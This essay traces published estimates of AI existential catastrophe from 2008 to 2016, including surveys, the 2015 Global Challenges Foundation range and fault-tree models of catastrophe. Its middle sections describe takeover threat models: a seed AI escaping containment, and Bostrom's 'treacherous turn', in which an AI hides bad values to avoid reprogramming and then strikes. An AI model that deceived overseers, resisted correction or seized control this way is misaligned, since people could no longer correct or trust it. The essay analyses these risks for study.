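# AI catastrophe estimates from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference to The Precipice (2020)

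## What was being estimated, and what had been said before 2015

Some researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster from which humanity would never recover. Between January 2015 and the spring of 2020, a few people and surveys estimated its probability. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body concerned with worldwide risks, published a range of 0–10% in 2015. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers produced a median of 5%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated 10% in 2019, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one in ten in *The Precipice* (2020). People who have since published their own figures have often described them as higher or lower than these.

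There are no past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against. They are judgements that depend heavily on the exact question asked. The four estimates differ in their definition of catastrophe, the period they cover and their assumptions.

### The quantities and how they differ

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia would also qualify. Someone who gives 3% to extinction, 1% to such a collapse and 2% to such a dystopia therefore gives 6% to existential catastrophe. The gap between the probabilities of extinction and existential catastrophe could be wide for AI, because a machine that took permanent control of the world might not kill everyone.

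Loss of expected value is how much worse the future is on average because of some risk, and it includes partial damage. A 20% chance of losing half the future's value and a 10% chance of losing all of it are both a 10% loss of expected value. Christiano's 10% is a loss of expected value, whereas Ord's one in ten is the chance of a catastrophe.

A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, usually that people build machines about as capable as humans. If the chance of building them is 50%, and the chance that they then cause a catastrophe is 10%, the unconditional chance of catastrophe by this route is 5% (0.5 × 0.1). Two people who agree on how dangerous such machines would be can still publish very different unconditional figures because their timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability) differ.

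A survey's headline figure also depends on which average is reported. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 92%, the median (the middle answer) is 2% and the mean is 20%. Answers about catastrophe are often lopsided in this way, so readers learn little from what "the average expert said" unless they know which average was used.

Estimates also differ in their horizon, the period they cover. Aird (2020) collected existential-risk estimates in a public database and made some of them comparable by assuming that the risk is the same every year. On that assumption, a chance *p* over *N* years implies a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*N*). A 19% risk over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 works out at 0.23% a year, or about 20% a century. The conversion is reasonable for asteroids but much less so for AI, where most of the danger presumably falls in the years after people first build very capable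 machines. A horizon that ends just before those years would exclude nearly all of that danger.

### Figures in circulation before 2015

In 1972, more than forty years before the Puerto Rico conference, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote Michie's summary of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie reported no percentages.

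The percentages that came later mostly covered every cause of disaster together, and none of the three given here isolates AI. Aird lists estimates by the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. In 1996 Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or perhaps more, which is only about 7% a century if the risk is constant. In 2002 Bostrom thought the chance of an existential disaster was probably at least 25%, without giving a time frame. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century were no better than even. His figure is the most alarming of the three, but it covers the fall of civilisation, which the species could survive.

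The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, held in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008, produced a separate estimate for AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians from an informal survey of participants. For each of eight kinds of disaster, respondents guessed the chance that before 2100 it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. AI tied with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction on the list, ahead of all wars (4%), the worst engineered pandemic (2%) and nuclear war (1%). The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

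In the AI row, the median estimate is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, while for nuclear war the medians are 10% and 1%. Respondents seem to have assumed that an AI disaster past a certain size would leave no survivors.

The 5% estimate deserves little weight, and Sandberg and Bostrom were open about why. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to assign more probability to an event once it has been split into vivid parts. They plotted every answer as a grey dot but did not state how many people replied. The respondents had also all chosen to spend several days at a conference about global catastrophe. Still, the question was clear. It named an outcome and a date, and it was unconditional, so respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody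 builds a superintelligent machine by 2100.

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a more systematic poll in 2012 and 2013. They sent an online questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. To avoid the associations of older terms, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. (The 2016 survey kept the term, shortened to HLMI, but set a higher bar, requiring unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.) Respondents first said when they expected such a machine. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave 18% to the worst option, 13% to "on balance bad", and 52% to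 the two good options.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
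| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The headline figure depends heavily on who answered. Weighted by replies, the two conference groups average about 22% and the other two about 7%, and the conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Their members had also attended events that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise, so they knew whose questions they were answering. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer. Three gave one, and their dates for high-level machine intelligence were no later overall than those of the people who had replied at first. That is a very small sample, and the comparison covered only dates, so it doesn't show whether the people who never replied would have thought catastrophe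 less likely.

In the same poll, the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. The mean was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some respondents entered very late years. The paper gives only means for the catastrophe question.

The 18% and the 5% from 2008 measure different things. The 5% is an unconditional median for extinction by 2100. The 18% is a mean, assumes the machine is built, has no end date, and includes catastrophes short of extinction. Each of these differences would tend to make the later number larger even if nobody's opinion had changed, so the two figures don't show that experts had grown more worried. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

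In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, said humanity had about a two-thirds chance of surviving AI. He then lowered this to 50% for a truly superintelligent machine and 60% for AI in general. He remarked that the number "fluctuates a lot". Aird, who records the exchange, could not tell whether Armstrong meant extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly. A year later, Armstrong co-wrote the Global Challenges Foundation report with its 0–10% estimate.

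### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than humans in nearly every field could have almost any final goal, that most such goals would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that its makers might get only one chance to set the goal correctly. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book. Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that it intensified a debate that he, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek had started with an article in the spring of 2014.

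Some in the field disputed the timeline, which is the first factor in an unconditional estimate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that human-level AI would certainly not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and when asked whether he meant 99%, replied "No wimpy 99%. 100%." Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If Brooks was right, the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind within a few decades was close to zero, however dangerous such a machine would be once built.

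Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with four others, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its first large project was a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The organisers wanted to bring together leading AI researchers, many of whom regarded talk of AI risk as scaremongering, and the people who worried about it. To encourage people to come, by Tegmark's account, they chose a beach resort in midwinter, let people attend free at Tallinn's expense, and picked the least alarming title they could think of. They also kept journalists out and promised that nobody's statements would be shared outside the conference without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) page.

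The AI researchers who came included Russell, co-author of the standard textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific association; Ilya Sutskever; and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind. Musk also came, as did economists, lawyers and philosophers. The group photograph in Tegmark's book also shows Bostrom, Sandberg and many of the people behind the estimates of the next five years: Armstrong, Christiano, Ord, and Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey. Ord and Sandberg had already helped to word the questionnaire for the 2012–13 poll. Aird warns that published estimates of existential risk are unlikely to be independent, since many of the estimators had talked at length and seen each other's numbers. Several of the people in the photograph later gave estimates near 10%, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers.

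Two documents came out of the meeting. The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and its firmest sentence is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January. The total later passed 8,000. Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015).

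The letter came with a paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Much of it concerns near-term issues, including jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and the reliability of software. On reliability, the paper distinguishes building a system correctly from building the correct system. It illustrates the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and so keeps emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The worry about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals or behaviour depart from what people want, is this problem on a larger scale.

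On the long term, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark say that efforts to build AI with human breadth have a "non-negligible" chance of success in the foreseeable future, but they don't give a number. They argue that few researchers could confidently deny this, because experts have a poor record with such denials. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. In their view, this chance is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys insurance without believing that a fire is likely. The argument is sound, and it was probably good diplomacy, because people who would never have agreed on a percentage could all accept it. But it covers only the chance that the technology works, and they don't state how likely disaster would be afterwards.

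No probability of catastrophe appears to be on record from the conference. The letter contains none, and the promise of confidentiality kept any guesses people exchanged there private. The organisers did publish the result of a poll on timelines, in two versions. Tegmark writes that the AI researchers at the meeting gave a median of 2055 for human-level AI, while the Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, in nearly the same wording, gives 2045. Both add that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says that most of the researchers at the meeting expected human-level AI before 2060, which fits either date.

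Either way, the group's estimate was close to earlier ones. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a review by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, found seven surveys before 2016 that asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of human-level AI. Their medians ranged from 2035 to 2050. AI Impacts suspected these dates were too early, because people who expect quick success are more likely to work on general AI and to attend conferences about it.

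### AlphaGo and GPT-2

Two advances during the next five years made short timelines easier to believe. In March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search exhaustively, and many specialists had expected computers to need about another decade to beat the best players. AlphaGo had learned to recognize promising moves by training on records of human games and then by playing against itself.

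In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained only to predict the next word in text from the web. It could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. It could also do some translation, summarising and question answering without specific training for these tasks, though often poorly. OpenAI at first held back the largest version for fear of misuse, then released it that November.

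## The Global Challenges Foundation report of 2015 and the fault-tree models that followed

In February 2015, a month after the Puerto Rico conference, the Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of an "infinite impact" from AI within the next 100 years at 0–10%. Armstrong wrote the chapter that describes the twelve risks one by one. Dennis Pamlin, who ran the project for the foundation, wrote and edited everything else, including the chapter of probabilities, so the 0–10% is not simply Armstrong's own opinion.

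### How Pamlin and Armstrong chose and defined the risks

Seth Baum, who directs an American think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, led a review of the literature. The reviewers searched academic databases, listed 178 relevant books and reports, and checked which risks were covered in 40 publications that survey several global risks. A risk qualified if the literature suggested that it could have an infinite impact, and if people could reduce either its probability or its damage. Nearby gamma-ray bursts failed the second condition because people could do neither. Pamlin and Armstrong left out tsunamis because the damage is too limited, and population growth because it causes harm through other risks, such as climate change.

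Pamlin and Armstrong then checked the list against the priorities of leading organisations and discussed it at two workshops in January 2014, one in Oxford with risk researchers and one in London with people from finance. After the workshops they added one item, the collapse of the global economic and political system, and removed none. They thank Bostrom, Müller, Ord and Sandberg, among others, for their help, so the report's AI estimate isn't independent of the earlier ones.

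Pamlin and Armstrong used "infinite impact" to mean either that civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or that all human life ends. This is narrower than Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide dictatorship that kept civilisation running would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but probably not an infinite impact.

The report also gave each risk a second probability, for reaching the "infinite threshold", a level of damage that could lead first to the collapse of civilisation and later to an infinite impact. Experts consulted for the report suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a provisional marker. A disaster can cross the threshold without leading to an infinite impact, since the survivors may recover.

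### The estimates for AI and for other risks

For most of the risks, the two probabilities are very far apart. The table gives the full report's figures for AI and four other risks, each for a 100-year period. The last column is the threshold figure divided by the figure for infinite impact.

| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
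| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 50,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | about 77 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | same range |

Pamlin and Armstrong thought a natural pandemic was about as likely as nuclear war to cross the threshold, but far less likely to wipe out humanity, because a disease leaves buildings, machines and most of the natural world intact for the survivors. Secondary lists don't always reproduce these figures correctly. Aird, who had not read the full report and relied on a review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, gives 0.0001% for an infinite impact from synthetic biology, a hundredth of the original figure. This matches the figure for pandemics, so somebody may have copied the wrong row.

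AI has the same range in both columns because Pamlin and Armstrong regarded it as close to all or nothing. They wrote that most experts assumed an AI able to push civilisation past the threshold would probably be able to cause an infinite impact too, since it would escape control very quickly. In the executive summary they went further and called extremely intelligent AI a unique risk, because extinction is more likely than lesser harm. Their argument is close to Bostrom's in *Superintelligence* that a machine gathering resources for goals that ignored human survival would end up building a world without humans. Armstrong contrasted AI with other disasters in Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, saying that nuclear war, epidemics and supervolcanoes could easily kill 95% of people but that it is very hard for them to kill everyone.

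The respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey had apparently reasoned similarly. But the argument only applies to an AI powerful enough to take over the world. The executive summary also mentions AI-enabled warfare, which could presumably kill two billion people and leave the rest alive. Including it should make the threshold figure higher than the figure for infinite impact. A range as wide as 0–10% doesn't show any such difference, because 4% for the threshold and 2% for infinite impact would both fall within it.

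### Why AI has a range

AI is the only one of the twelve risks with a range. Nine of the others have a single figure for the threshold, and eight of those also have a single figure for infinite impact. Global system collapse and bad global governance have no figures.

Pamlin and Armstrong assessed each risk on three points: how well people understood the sequence of events from the present to an infinite impact, how much data there was on each step, and what kind of estimates already existed. Without a known sequence, they argued, people can only make educated guesses. AI did badly on all three points, and they described it as the risk people knew least about. Nobody could say in detail what a working AI of the relevant kind would look like, let alone trace the steps from 2015 to a disaster, and the only estimates came from a small group that included many people with "a passion for AI".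 There wasn't even general agreement that AI could have such effects, and the range's lower bound of zero allows for the possibility that it can't.

The range has no central value, and nothing in the report justifies reading it as 5%. It is also so wide that it is nearly useless for ranking AI against the other risks. The eight single figures for infinite impact add up to about 0.14%, most of it from a catch-all category of unknown consequences (the climate figure covers 200 years, the rest 100). The range for AI includes both 1%, which is about seven times that total, and 0.01%, which is level with synthetic biology.

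Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers "placeholder estimates", described those for AI as guesstimates by interested experts, and expected that some might change by orders of magnitude. They published them anyway because people who see no number for a risk tend to plan as though the number were zero. That is a decent reason to publish an estimate, but it is not evidence that the top of the range should be 10% rather than 3% or 40%.

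### Armstrong's spoken estimate

In the 2014 interview that Aird records, Armstrong put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at 33–50%, far above the 0–10% range.

Some of the gap probably arises because the two estimates answer different questions. Armstrong seems to have been estimating the risk if people built such a machine, at any date, while the report covers 100 years and allows for the possibility that nobody builds one. But this difference can't easily explain the whole gap. If the chance of disaster given a superintelligent machine is 50%, the chance over the century stays at or below 10% only if the chance of building the machine in that time is no more than 20% (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the chance of disaster is 33% instead, the limit is about 30%. Those limits imply long timelines by the standards of the people Armstrong worked with. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's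 poll saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, only 25 years after the report, though such a machine need not be superintelligent.

The two figures probably came from different processes. The report's range was an attempt to compile other people's estimates, while the spoken figures were one co-author's impression, which changed during a single conversation. Neither is strong evidence, and their disagreement shows how much of a co-author's own view a published range can leave out.

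### How a fault tree works

For the next phase of the project, Pamlin and Armstrong promised to replace the placeholders using expert elicitation (structured questioning of specialists), simulations and fault trees. Engineers in the nuclear industry developed the fault tree to find out how a whole system can fail, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The analyst starts from the accident, known as the top event, and works down, asking at each level what would have to happen for the event above to occur.

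Logic gates connect the levels. Under an AND gate, every event below must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The analyst adds the probabilities and then subtracts the overlap, because the sum counts the cases where both events happen twice. For two independent events with probabilities *a* and *b*:

- AND: *a* × *b*
- OR: *a* + *b* − *a* × *b*

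Suppose a hospital wants to know its chance of losing all power in a given year. This happens if the grid fails AND the backup fails. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start OR the fuel runs out. Suppose the grid has a 10% chance of failing, the generator has a 5% chance of not starting, and the fuel has a 4% chance of running out. The backup then fails with probability 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.088, and the hospital loses all power with probability 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.0088, a little under 1%.

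The independence of the events is often doubtful. The storm that brings down the grid may also block the roads, so that fuel runs out in 40% of grid failures instead of 4%. The backup then fails with probability 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.43, and the chance of a blackout rises to 4.3%, nearly five times as high. An analyst who multiplies probabilities under an AND gate therefore has to estimate each one after the first given that the earlier events have happened.

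### Barrett and Baum's pathways to catastrophe

Baum and his colleague Anthony Barrett applied the method to AI, with partial funding from a Future of Life Institute grant. The top event of the model in their 2016 paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They deliberately left "major global catastrophe" open, except to specify that it includes extinction and that losing control to a machine does not count by itself. A superintelligence that ruled forever and treated people well would therefore not trigger the top event.

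The model follows one story. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself or design a better successor. Successive versions become superintelligent, a process known as takeoff. The result gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
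2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so nothing stops the takeoff or keeps the resulting machine from gaining a decisive advantage.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

These six conditions are joined by AND gates, so this kind of catastrophe can't happen if any one of them is missing. The tree leaves out other kinds of disaster, such as a war fought with much less capable AI. A complete tree for AI would need an OR gate at the top with further branches beneath it, and its total probability would be at least as high.

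Barrett and Baum divided some conditions further. People could create a seed AI by designing something new or by emulating a human brain, which requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. For condition 4, they distinguished three approaches, which were proving mathematically before launch that the AI's goals are safe, training the AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, and anything else. Each approach could fail before or during takeoff for any of five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, there is a coding or hardware error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. This gives 30 ways to fail. They also marked where people might intervene, for example by setting up review boards for risky projects or by encouraging safety research.

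Barrett and Baum labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type to draw. Four kinds of safety measure might go into a seed AI before takeoff, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. If any one of them is enough, safety fails only when all four fail (an AND gate), but if all four are necessary, safety fails when any one does (an OR gate). If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the AND gate would give a 6% chance of overall failure and the OR gate 94%. Better estimates for the individual measures would do little to resolve a difference that large. Researchers would first have to find out what it takes to make a machine's goals safe.

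Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities. They wrote that many of the inputs were highly uncertain and that rigorous figures would require much more research.

### Putting numbers on the Bostrom–Goertzel disagreement

A year later, Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried numerical inputs for three of the six conditions. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), they derived these inputs from a published dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher on general AI who had criticised *Superintelligence* in two articles.

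The dispute over containment (condition 3) concerns whether people would notice in time that an AI has bad values. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. It behaves well at first because it understands that people would otherwise reprogram it. Goertzel replied that lies quickly become hard to keep consistent. He argued that an AI of middling intelligence would misbehave openly before it learned that people disapproved and worked out how to hide its behaviour. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".

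On condition 4, Bostrom argued that human values are complicated and that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to build. Goertzel, following the researcher Kaj Sotala, accepted that values are harder to learn than most concepts, but pointed out that AI systems were getting better at learning complicated things. On condition 5, Bostrom expected an AI to protect its existing goals, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He conceded that values this abstract could be compatible with much that people today would find abhorrent.

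Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability that the condition holds, then weighted the two by how convincing they found them.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 4. People fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
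| 5. AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

They set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the remaining three numbers. With their own weights, this is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%. Equal weights give 26%, Bostrom's positions alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%.

Baum and colleagues inferred all these numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments, with little effort by their own account, so 51% is not Bostrom's own estimate, nor is 10% Goertzel's. All four results are conditional on people building a seed AI, because the probability of condition 2 was set to 1. Baum and colleagues thought this far from guaranteed. If its chance were 20%, the 25% would fall to 5%. They considered 25% likely to be too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude, and added that if Bostrom and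 Goertzel were both wrong, the probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

The near match between 25% and 26% is a coincidence. Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on two conditions and with Bostrom on one. Equal weights raise the first two factors and lower the third, and these changes nearly cancel.

The method also treats the three disputes as independent, so Bostrom being right about one doesn't make him more likely to be right about the others. That is questionable, because a person's views on all three may depend on how closely they expect advanced AI to resemble a human mind. If one of the two men were right about everything, and each were equally likely to be that one, the result would be the average of 51% and 10%, about 31%, instead of 26%. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

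### What a tree of guesses can show

Small differences in the inputs make a large difference to the result. Giving each of Barrett and Baum's six conditions a 90% chance yields 53% for the whole, while 80% yields 26% and 50% yields under 2%. Few people could say confidently whether their belief in one of these conditions is nearer 80% or 90%, yet choosing 90% over 80% for all six doubles the result. A shorter chain, such as the two-step product that Ord used in 2020, compounds fewer errors, but each step has to cover more. Because the tree's inputs are guesses, the 2017 results can't replace the 2015 placeholder of 0–10% with a measurement, and they give no reason to raise or lower that range.

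The tree is more useful for showing where two positions disagree. The probability that people fail to make the AI's goals safe is 2.25 times as high on Bostrom's position as on Goertzel's. The ratio is 1.9 for the AI failing to make its own goals safe, and only 1.2 for containment failing. Multiplied together, these ratios account for the fivefold gap between 51% and 10%. On these inputs, settling the argument about the treacherous turn would change the estimate little, while evidence on how readily machines learn human values would change it a lot. This conclusion also depends on guesses, since Baum and colleagues chose the small gap on containment themselves, reasoning that spotting bad values is only one part of containment. But critics can see which number to challenge, which they can't do with a bare estimate of 0–10%.

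*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written almost a decade later, still describes analyses of catastrophic AI risk as hard to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting limits on acceptable risk.

Some conclusions hold even without good estimates of the inputs, because the outcome of an AND gate can't be more probable than its least probable condition. Someone who puts the chance of failing to make a machine's goals safe at 1% or less must also put this route to catastrophe at 1% or less, whatever they think about takeoff or containment. To believe that catastrophe by this route is more likely than not, a person must believe the same of each of the six conditions.

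## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Pamlin and Armstrong had noted that existing estimates of AI risk came from a small group that included many enthusiasts. In spring 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts surveyed a much wider group, machine learning researchers in general. They worked with Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang of Yale and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

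### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The team paid respondents for the questionnaire, which took about 12 minutes. In its opening text, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the team acknowledged that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for "current best guesses".

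Each respondent received a random subset of the questions. The team asked about 32 narrow tasks but showed each person only four, so each task's forecast comes from 24 to 52 people. The question about catastrophe went to nearly everyone, and Grace (2017) counts 355 answers to it in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. That is three more than the paper's total number of respondents, presumably because the two counts treat unfinished questionnaires differently.

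Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, covering every task instead of most professions. They told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore roles such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

### The outcome question

Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five descriptions of its overall long-run effect on humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad".

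These medians add up to 80% rather than 100% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and the person in the middle for one outcome need not be in the middle for another. Scott Alexander gave the neutral figure as 40% on his blog Slate Star Codex, but the figure in the paper is 20%. Subtracting the other four medians from 100% leaves 40%.

Fewer than 5% of the researchers expected a catastrophe, though the 5% figure is also easy to misread as that share. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), only 3% of the 2016 respondents, or about eleven people, gave the worst outcome a probability of 50% or more.

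The paper gives no mean for this question. It was probably above 5%, since a few high answers often pull up the mean on questions about catastrophe. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which the median for "extremely bad" was 2% and the mean was 7%. Alexander thought the 2016 results looked much like those of the 100 most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, but he was comparing a median from 2016 with that group's mean of 8% for existential catastrophe. The 2016 respondents may have been at least as worried as that group.

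Respondents did not have to say when the bad outcome would happen. A respondent who expected HLMI in 2200 and gave it a 5% chance of ending humanity a century later would have answered 5%. So would one who expected HLMI within 20 years and gave it a 5% chance of ending humanity in that same period. Only respondents who doubted that HLMI would ever exist had to set aside part of their own view, and the answers don't show how many of them there were.

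The category was loose, with extinction given only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. It would presumably include a permanent dystopia, which makes it similar to Ord's existential catastrophe, but it might also include a terrible century from which humanity recovered. The question didn't specify a cause, so respondents could count a war fought with HLMI or a dictator's use of it as well as unaligned AI. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, it added two questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answers were 5% and 10%. This suggests that many people had disasters of that size in mind when they answered the original question, though the 2022 respondents were a different group.

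### Timelines and framing effects

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. To produce it, Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. These dates are conditional on scientific work continuing without major disruption.

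Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, which is 77 years later than the 50% forecast for HLMI. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because the work in all human occupations is presumably part of "every task".

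Unlike the group asked about HLMI, respondents asked about full automation first had to give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Considering particular jobs probably made them think of obstacles that the abstract definition of HLMI did not. Alexander suspected a similar effect with AI research, the job respondents knew best and expected to be automated last of the four.

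A smaller change of wording also mattered. The team asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both. In practice people nearly always gave later forecasts when they had to supply the probability. Grace compiled the raw medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

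| Question | Median time to a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years | Median chance at the longest date asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, asked directly | 40 years | 10% | 30% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour, asked after specific jobs | 90 years | 0.01% | 3% within 50 years |

Respondents asked for a date gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while those asked for a probability gave it 30% over the same period. At 20 years, the answers to the two questions differ by a factor of a thousand.

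Forecasts also varied by where researchers had been undergraduates, with a combined forecast of 30 years until HLMI for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Citation counts and seniority didn't predict a researcher's forecast. More than half of those who answered a question about disagreement still thought their own date differed "not much" from the typical researcher's.

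### How far framing affects the 5%

Grace and colleagues tried only one wording of the outcome question, so nobody knows how much another would have changed the answers. People who have to divide 100% among five options may feel that each deserves a share, and a respondent with no opinion could reasonably put 20% on each, which would raise the figure for "extremely bad". Asking respondents to describe a specific route to extinction first might have lowered their answers, as thinking about surgeons and shop staff did for full automation. Or it might have made disaster more vivid and raised their answers, as in the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom worried about in 2008.

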